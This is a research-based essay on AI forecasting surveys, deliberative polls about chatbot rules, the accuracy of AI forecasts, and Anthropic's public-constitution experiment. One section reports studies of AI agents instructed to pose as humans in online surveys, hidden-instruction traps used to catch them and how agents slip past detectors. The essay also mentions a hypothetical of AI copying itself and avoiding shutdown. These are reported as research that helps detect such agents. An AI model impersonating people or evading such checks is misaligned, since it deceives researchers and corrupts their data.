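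LEAP's organisers have repeated only one question, asking panellists in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. Panellists answered on Nate Silver's ten-level Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their broad effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10 (the epoch).

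Panellists gave a probability for each level. A panellist's expected level is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability. The table shows the averages that the Forecasting Research Institute reports. The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 who answered both times.

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
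| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These changes are small. The average expert's expected level rose by 0.2, which is equivalent to moving 10 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 9. The change looks bigger if we count only the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose level 8 rose from 38% to 53%, and the superforecasters' most common choice moved from 7 to 8. But this measure can exaggerate how much people changed their minds, because someone who gives two levels 30% and 31% can switch favourites after a tiny change.

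Participants also moved in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. While 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. If these percentages refer to the 264 participants, about 40 people made a large move up and 29 a large move down. If large moves were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur more than one time in five, so the large moves alone are weak evidence of an upward trend.

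### Feedback, events, drop-outs and chance

A panel's average can change because members saw each other's answers, because something happened in the world, because different people answered, or because people answer a hard question a little differently each time.

Events can affect answers even within a single wave. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long a human expert would take. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored just over three hours. Only panellists who answered in the last few days could take this result into account.

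LEAP's first three waves included 399 experts and superforecasters. Comparing only people who answered both times leaves out about 135 of them, because they left, skipped one of the two waves or joined after the first. They may have changed their minds more than those who stayed, or less.

LEAP's design cannot isolate the effect of feedback, because any panellist could read the published results and the organisers did not withhold them from a comparison group. The superforecasters moved up to roughly where the experts had started, which is consistent with the experts having persuaded them, but the experts also moved up, away from both of the other groups. A common cause, such as the release of better models, explains both rises more simply than persuasion between the groups does. The experts may still have read each other's arguments and found the more dramatic ones convincing.

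### Four months of trying to persuade

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried much harder to change minds in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, writing with the institute, counts 169 participants. Of these, 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers, and the other 89 were superforecasters. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes four stages in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

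1. Participants made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that the two kinds had to work together.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

Participants explained their forecasts at every stage. They also voted for the teammates whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash.

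The table shows the median probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| | First stage | End of tournament |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap | 5.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Ratio | 12 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

The gap halved in percentage points but shrank by only about a third as a ratio. Karger puts little weight on this convergence, which was not typical of the tournament. He thinks persuasion or news about AI safety at the time may have caused it. Both groups lowered their estimates, which took the superforecasters further from the experts' original position. In LEAP, too, both groups moved in the same direction.

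Drop-outs may also have lowered the experts' median. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives drop-out rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

When a group is small, a change in who answers can shift its median a lot. A survey after the tournament repeated a question about whether world output would, in some year before 2100, exceed its previous record by more than 15%. Among AI experts, the median probability fell from 25% to 5%, but by Hadshar's figures five experts had answered the first time and 23 the second, so the drop may not reflect a change of mind. ChatGPT also came out while the later survey was open, which would more naturally have raised such forecasts than lowered them.

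Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in their academic paper on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that neither side materially changed the other's views. This is puzzling if people weigh evidence impartially, because each side should treat the other's estimate as evidence. They suggest that participants instead looked for support for what they already believed, especially on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. However, an unbiased person who thinks the danger begins only with much more capable AI would also make such forecasts.

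Several participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one said they had waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another said they could not remember ever changing their mind in a comment thread that people read and answered at different times.

A follow-up in April and May 2023 gives some reason to doubt that explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger estimates that participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject. He thinks they understood each other's arguments by the end, yet they hardly converged. But the organisers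 chose people who disagreed strongly, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade.

The 22 participants also forecast how they would react to events before 2030. On average, the answer to even the most informative question they considered would close only about one point of the 25-point gap. The sceptics said their estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, if an independent body such as METR concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They gave that conclusion only about a 1% chance.

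The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, of an AI disaster within the next thousand years that causes extinction or at least halves the population and greatly reduces wellbeing. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing, which another round of comments is unlikely to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the tournament's experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on short-run questions, so their records don't resolve it either. Karger suggests asking such groups which policies they support, because they may still agree on those.

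### When the public discusses AI

Deliberative polls provide better evidence about the effects of discussion because many include a control group. The organisers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing materials, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The control group only answers the two surveys.

Meta held a community forum with Stanford University in October 2023 on how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States with 1,108 controls. The table shows the change in participants' average rating minus the change in the controls' average rating, with statistically significant differences in bold. Most proposals had average ratings between about 3 and 8.

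| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | **−1.15** | −0.46 | **−0.49** | **−0.60** |
| They do so if the user is informed and can delete the history | **+0.57** | +0.33 | **+0.99** | **+0.51** |
| Chatbots rely mainly on sources from the user's own country | +0.30 | **+1.01** | +0.13 | +0.39 |
| People use chatbots in relationships without telling the other person | **−0.73** | **+0.45** | +0.27 | −0.27 |

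The results on past conversations are the most convincing, because opinions shifted in the same direction in all four countries. After discussion, people cared more about whether the user knew and had control. On secret help in relationships, Brazilians and Germans shifted in opposite directions relative to their control groups.

Across 36 items and four countries, 30 of the 144 differences were significant. Chance alone would produce about seven, so discussion probably had some effect, but several of the 30 may be flukes.

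Some results look different when participants are compared with the control group. German participants lowered their rating of chatbots that seem as human as possible without the user's knowledge by about 0.69 points. The German controls lowered theirs by 0.50 without discussing anything, so discussion can account for only 0.19 points, which is not significant. German participants barely changed their rating of secret help in relationships. They differed significantly from the controls mainly because the controls' rating fell by 0.57.

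The comparison is still imperfect. Only 39% of the people invited to the discussions took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Before any discussion, German participants rated reliance on national sources 0.70 points lower than the controls did. Part of their later rise, the largest in Germany, may have been a return to a more typical answer.

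Participants also became more positive about AI's overall impact, by 4 to 9 percentage points depending on the country. But the share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points between the surveys. Some people may have become more positive because they tried a chatbot, regardless of what they heard in the discussions.

Stanford has since held more of these polls. In October 2024, nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, and 1,033 controls did not, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions. It had 202 participants and 273 controls from across the United States, and 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado. A shift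 in the Colorado group would have to be large to stand out from chance because the group was so small.

In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents in a forum involving Meta, Microsoft and other companies. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were cautious about medical and financial uses but open to them if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind, since a person could oppose an agent that spends her money without asking and support one that asks first throughout the forum.

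Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues ran another deliberation with a control group, on the use of AI in decision-making. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* reports that participants became more supportive overall after learning about specific uses.

Before-and-after results without a control group are harder to interpret. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes online discussions in which participants said, before and after, whether the public has useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. The share saying yes rose every time. But people who have just spent time giving their insights may be reluctant to call them useless, even if nobody else's arguments changed their minds.

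### An experiment that would settle it

The Millennium Project's published report gives only the final ratings from its real-time Delphi. We therefore cannot tell whether any of the 75% who gave the off-switch a top score had first scored it lower. Publishing first and last answers would show how much people changed their ratings, but not why.

To find out why people change their answers between stages, the organisers would need a control group, as in some Delphi experiments. After everyone had answered alone, the organisers would randomly choose half to see the group's results and reasons, and both halves would answer again on the same dates. News and second thoughts would affect both halves alike. If the average rose by 0.3 with feedback and 0.2 without it, feedback would account for about 0.1. Showing some people only figures and others only reasons, as Rowe and Wright did, would help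 to distinguish people who followed the majority from those who were persuaded.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) shows why a comparison group matters. In this experiment on policy opinions, some people reflected with the help of AI before a group discussion. Their opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points from start to finish, compared with 0.76 in a group that did a static version of the exercise and 0.79 in the control group. Without those other groups, the movement might have been attributed to the AI. Slightly more of the AI-guided group's change happened before the discussion began.

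LEAP could run such an experiment by delaying publication until everyone had answered twice, but it might need more people. If individual changes follow a bell curve, the share of panellists who moved by more than one point implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. With 264 people split into two equal groups, the experiment would reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 points or more, which is larger than the experts' entire shift in nine months. Detecting an effect of 0.1 points would take about 2,500 people. The organisers could reduce that number by asking several related questions. If the answers to some of these would be known within a year, they could also check whether the people who changed their minds had become more accurate.

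## How far can the answers be trusted?

The surveys are fairly good evidence of what interested, well-informed people believe. They are weaker evidence of what everyone else believes, and weaker still of what will happen. Forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low, and in one large survey, changing the wording shifted the answer by decades. AI agents can fill in online questionnaires for a few cents, though few seem to do so yet.

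*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and suggests that LEAP's repeated questioning of the same people addresses some of them. Repetition helps show whether panellists change their minds, but it probably doesn't correct selection bias, because a panel that starts with too many enthusiasts is likely to have too many in later waves as well.

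### Who takes part

People who answer an open invitation usually care about the subject already. Wood could accept this because he was collecting arguments. LEAP's organisers publish figures for whole groups, so they have to correct for it. They give more weight to the kinds of people who make up a smaller share of respondents than of those invited.

Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of the experts who responded to LEAP's first wave had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and it includes many people worried about AI. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Weighting lowered the effective altruism share to 12% and raised the laboratory share to 16%, so each laboratory employee's answers counted about twice.

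Suppose experts with ties to effective altruism give rapid AI progress a 40% chance on average, and other experts give it 20%. If 28% of respondents have such ties, the unweighted average is 0.28 × 40 + 0.72 × 20, or 25.6%. Reducing that group's weight to 14% lowers the average to 22.8%, which is correct if the people who replied think like those who did not.

If only one in ten of the other experts replied, and the rest would have said 10%, the true average is 11% for the other experts and about 15% for everyone invited. The weighted result is still 22.8%, and the organisers cannot detect the error because they don't have the non-respondents' answers.

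Murphy and colleagues report that weighting hardly changed their results. The median effect across questions was zero, and the largest shift in any expert forecast was 0.38 standard deviations. This is reassuring about the traits they measured, such as age, education and employer, but much less so about interest in AI, which probably affects both whether people reply and what they forecast.

The problem is greater for LEAP's public panel, because most of its members had already stayed with earlier projects that lasted several weeks. Giving more weight to the panel's Republicans over 50, for example, does not add the views of Republicans of that age who would quit a survey after five minutes.

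The organisers checked whether carelessness or poor understanding explained the public's answers. They matched 832 panel members to their earlier forecasts on 24 short-term questions, such as Meta's share price on a given day. They then compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half on 68 forecasts about AI. The more accurate half expected less progress than the other half in 28% of cases and more in 22%, with no significant difference in the rest. Lack of forecasting skill therefore doesn't seem to explain why the public expects less from AI than experts do.

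Weighting also fails when a group is almost absent. In the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, two of the experts who gave their region were in Africa and three were in Latin America. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so if the organisers had weighted by population, each of the two experts there would have accounted for almost a tenth of the result.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed a larger sample, 2,778 AI researchers, in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates. Their larger problem was that the answers depended on how they asked the questions.

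### When the wording decides the number

In November 2025, LEAP's first report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But LEAP had asked what percentage of its panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" as the best description of what had happened, rather than how likely rapid progress was.

Three people with very different beliefs show why this matters:

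- Ann thinks rapid progress is impossible. She is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" anyway, because some people are always impressed. She answers 23%.
- Ben thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that every panellist will say so, and a 77% chance that none will. On average he expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", so he also answers 23%.
- Carla gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it does not. Her average is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 10, so she answers 17%.

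Only Ben's answer equals his probability of rapid progress. Ann's probability is zero, and Carla's answer is well above hers.

After readers pointed out the mistake, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction could not establish which question people had thought they were answering. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had treated it as a question about probability.

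The organisers asked in this way because they reward accuracy, and in 2030 they will be able to count the panel's votes, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was "really" rapid. They also replied that their main findings rested on many other questions. That is fair, since this was one of 18. They could have avoided most of the trouble by asking for both the probability and the expected vote.

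Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario required a lot of progress. In it, AI was as skilled at freelance programming as in the slow scenario of Karger and colleagues' survey, and robots in some homes could make coffee and load the dishwasher. Respondents who expected AI to stall had no lower option, and the label "slow" implied that this was the least progress anyone should expect.

The organisers answered that they had asked for the best match, so "slow" included anything slower, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. That is a reasonable defence, but such a broad category makes the answers less informative. The experts' average of 28% for "slow" covers both a future of useful assistants and one in which AI barely improves.

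Background information can steer answers too. LEAP's organisers showed panellists a recent figure of 2% before asking them to forecast how much of Americans' working time would involve generative AI in 2030. The researchers who produced that figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18%, nine times the figure the panellists saw but only a little over four times the midpoint. If the panellists forecast by multiplying the figure they were shown, a better one might have led to a much higher forecast. The organisers also dropped a question about AI in school lessons because so many people had misread it.

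Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by asking some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asking others the same question about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, one would expect the dates to be close.

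Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the 69-year gap. The task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the occupation question did not. People asked about occupations had also just considered four particular jobs, including surgeon, and tried to name one of the last occupations that machines would take over. Thinking about these hard cases may have made full automation seem further away.

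Another comparison was cleaner because the questions differed only in what respondents had to fill in. Half were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied the number of years. The other half were given periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied the probability. Answers from people who supplied years put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 17 years away, compared with 34 years for people who supplied probabilities.

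Grace and colleagues dealt with this by combining the two versions. That keeps either wording from determining the whole result, but it doesn't show which is closer to what people believe. It also makes trends more reliable than dates. The combined forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and even the wording that produced later dates gave an earlier forecast in 2023 than the combined one from 2022.

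Estimates of small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among those who answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of events such as a lightning strike.

Summaries can cause misunderstandings even when the question is clear. In LEAP's fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' score on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. A blog post by the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many of them had also said the milestone would not mean much, partly because one of the many AI systems taking the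 test could pass by luck. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, and the institute's post did say the significance of the milestone was debated. But the objection is a good reason to read panellists' explanations along with their dates.

### Forecasts against events

Some forecasts can now be checked, either because their target dates have passed or because events exceeded them sooner. The table combines results from the 2022 Persuasion Tournament, reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, with later LEAP forecasts and outcomes collected in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

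| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Reached in July 2025 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Experts 75% by the end of 2030, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | Experts 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |
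| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, and people had solved one of them by 2025. AI solved another, on the equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, also found with AI. The median expert had given AI a 10% chance of contributing substantially to a solution by the end of 2027, and a mathematician on the panel had written that current AI seemed incapable of creative work at this level. Under the Brier score, where 0 is perfect, the 10% forecast scores 0.81, while a forecast of 50% would score 0.25.

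Some of the forecasts were low for a different reason. The prize rules require at least two years to pass after a solution appears, and several panellists thought this alone ruled out the earlier dates. They may have expected faster progress in the mathematics than their forecasts imply.

Results for METR's measure of software tasks are provisional until the year ends. But the experts' forecast for December was only about 20 minutes longer than the result METR published in May. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Superforecasters had been more doubtful than experts about AI's progress in 2022, so they may have learned from their mistakes.

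Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills (forecast 62%, actual 82%), and OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (forecast 60%, actual 72.6%).

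Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most over the past 18 months, and that experts also underestimated it, though by less. He thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. He cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054.

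Todd is a LEAP panellist who argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he is partly judging his own forecasts. He admits some bad misses, including giving a 7% chance of a solution to a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He also chose many of the comparisons after seeing the results. Several of them measure nearly the same thing, because whatever made models so much better at mathematics would have thrown off the forecasts for the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems together. Taken together, the comparisons are strong evidence that people underestimated AI in mathematics and programming, but weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated misses would be.

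People could also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described a very fast route to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the pace it described, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. At 75%, a development the scenario places two years ahead would take about two years and eight months.

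Participants in the Persuasion Tournament underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated green technology, which suggests that they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have known answers. On four AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.6 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

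Individual participants were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but they did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the group's median improved accuracy substantially, but not enough to beat the extended trend. A survey's median answer is therefore more reliable than most of its participants' individual answers, but on a question with a long, steady trend, extending that trend may be just as accurate.

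### From abilities to social effects

People who underestimated AI's ability at mathematics have not necessarily underestimated its effect on jobs. Todd notes that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. This was fairly easy to get right, since even people who expect enormous effects by 2040 could have predicted it.

An error about what AI will be able to do matters more if the forecaster tied its effects closely to those abilities. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave rapid progress a 14% chance and forecast annual growth of 2.5% in the late 2040s, or 3.5% if progress was rapid. If we treat these figures as averages, raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% lifts the growth forecast only to about 2.9%. For a much higher forecast, the economists would also have to expect rapid progress to increase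 growth by more.

Forecasts of timing are easier to correct. Suppose an economist expected AI to be able to run a warehouse in 2030, and warehouses to take ten years to convert. If AI reaches that level in 2026, she should move her forecast for the change from 2040 to 2036. She has no reason yet to expect conversion to take less than ten years, because the earlier arrival of capable AI isn't evidence that companies can replace their shelves faster.

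There is some evidence that AI use is also spreading faster than expected. Todd reports that most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed that level by July. These errors are much smaller than those in mathematics, but they concern adoption, which is more closely related to jobs and incomes.

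The record is an even weaker guide to disasters. In the Persuasion Tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risks.

### Answers written by AI

All of this assumes that people wrote the answers. Participants in paid online surveys can ask a chatbot for help with a question, or have an AI agent complete the whole form. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a study in which up to 24% of online workers used a language model on a task after researchers asked them not to. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, puts reported use at nearly a third for tasks that involve a lot of writing.

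In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents each complete a survey about AI 40 times without human help, and compared the results with those of 3,242 Americans. The survey asked respondents to give five words or phrases they associate with AI, rate matters such as trust, and explain one of their ratings in writing. It also contained traps, including instructions and a tick box that only software would notice.

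No trap caught every agent. Cloudflare, a common service for spotting automated traffic, caught none. But the agents failed in different places:

| Check | Agents caught every time |
|---|---|
| An instruction hidden in an invisible part of the page | All five that ran on an open-source framework |
| A record of attempts to paste text | Perplexity Comet and GPT Agent |
| Google's reCAPTCHA score | Browser Use and Manus |

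These three checks together would have caught all nine agents in all 360 attempts. They might not work for long, since anyone who knows about a hidden instruction can tell an agent to ignore it. Some honest people also paste text, so rejecting everyone who pastes will lose real answers.

The agents' written answers differed from people's far more than their ratings or timing did. This makes agents hard to detect in opinion polls, which consist mostly of ratings and choices. If an agent rates its trust in AI as 6 out of 10, nobody can tell from that number alone that a person didn't choose it.

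Cost used to discourage cheating, but three of the agents ran on a home computer for the price of the electricity, and most of the others cost 4 to 60 cents per survey. Rilla and colleagues paid their human participants £0.75. LEAP pays members of the public $8, so cheating there would be much more profitable.

Even so, fabrication appears to be rare on most platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* points out that agents' ability to complete surveys does not show that people are using them on a large scale. Its researchers found that AI had probably completed fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 platforms, according to *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026). The exception was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, at about 16%.

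If 40% of real respondents support a ban and every fabricated answer supports it too, a sample with 1% fabricated answers will show 40.6% support, a difference no pollster would notice. A sample with 16% fabricated answers will show almost 50%, making a minority view look like an even split.

The researchers relied on a detector made by Prolific, a survey platform that employs the lead author. In a test described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and misclassified none of 124 people. But the 125 came from only five systems, one of them Prolific's own, so the detector might miss an unfamiliar agent. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says the company also checks identity documents and refunds researchers twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an agent.

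Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that software for spotting AI-written text easily caught simple uses of a chatbot, but did little better than guessing when an AI agent played a particular person throughout the survey. Combining several clues from the agent's behaviour worked better.

Researchers can also ask respondents directly whether they are using AI. In experiments for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), agents often admitted to being AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. Rilla and colleagues told their agents to pose as humans, and only one of the nine regularly reported using AI. A direct question will therefore catch careless users more often than those determined to hide their use of AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* also recommends recording keystrokes and including attention checks that require a written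 answer. Blocking copy and paste lowered the quality of the data on Mechanical Turk.

*The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting widely for a short first study, then inviting only those who answered well to take part in the main one. LEAP's organisers did something similar when they built their public panel from proven participants. This probably protects the panel from agents better than an open invitation would, but it is also why the panel has so few people who dislike long surveys. An organiser who wants participants to be both real and typical may have to recruit them by post or telephone, which costs much more.

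## Has public input changed how AI systems are designed?

Public input has changed a few of the rules that developers use to shape their chatbots, but in each documented case the developer decided which changes to accept. In 2023 Anthropic trained a research model on principles that members of the public wrote, and it attributes one rule in its products to that experiment. OpenAI announced changes to its rules after a survey in 2025, but refused or postponed others that participants wanted.

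### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by a method called Constitutional AI, which starts from a written list of principles, the "constitution". During training, a grader model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices determine which responses the training rewards. Because the principles are in plain English, people who can't program can write them.

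Anthropic ran its experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to help direct technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. However, the organisers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, they had received a lot of nonsense.

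The sample was probably closer to Americans interested in AI than to Americans in general, because the filter required participants to have read about AI and talked about it. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would do little harm, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but having heard of one chatbot is a much weaker requirement.

Participants used Polis to vote on rules for a chatbot, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then turned the results into a constitution:

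1. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, unintelligible, irrelevant, duplicate or technically infeasible. About a quarter survived, 275 in all.
2. The team ranked these by Polis's measure of agreement across opinion groups, of which the software had found two.
3. Starting from the top, they accepted statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest accepted score was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees with it.
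4. Three people independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by discussion.
5. The team reworded the results as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The moderators' criteria limited what the public could influence. The moderators discarded "The AI should report illegal activity" because rewriting a chatbot's constitution does not give it a way to report anything. They also discarded a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. Both ideas may be bad, but they show that some participants wanted a say in what the system could do and who could use it, while the exercise covered only how it should answer.

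Requiring agreement from both groups also removed the most contested questions. It excluded both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The accepted principles are not ranked. If a user asks for help copying a film, "as helpful to the user as possible" conflicts with "as law abiding as possible", and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve such conflicts.

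### How the public's model differed

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The table gives some of the results. The Elo scores, a type of rating best known from chess, are based on people's comparisons of the models' responses.

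| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The models were equally capable. A gap of 22 Elo points means raters would prefer one model in about 53 of 100 comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the gap only just significant. They describe it in the text as a small advantage for Anthropic's constitution, although their table labels the row "harmfulness". *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's earlier announcement of the results, reports no significant difference.

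The clearest difference was in social bias. The test uses questions that don't include enough information to answer them, so a model shows bias if it falls back on a stereotype. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, including disability, though Anthropic calls the difference small. Anthropic trained only one model on each constitution, so it is hard to know how much the scores would vary if it trained both again.

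When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But on political survey questions, the public's model declined to give an opinion more often, so its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. This isn't necessarily a failure, because people who want an impartial chatbot don't want it to repeat their opinions.

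None of these tests directly measured whether a model followed its constitution. Anthropic also thinks it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same prompts. A principle about disability has little effect if few prompts produce two responses that differ in how they treat disabled people.

### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) credits the experiment with one addition to the constitution of the company's commercial models, a principle that encourages respect for disability rights. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution that explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants. This document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks external reviewers.

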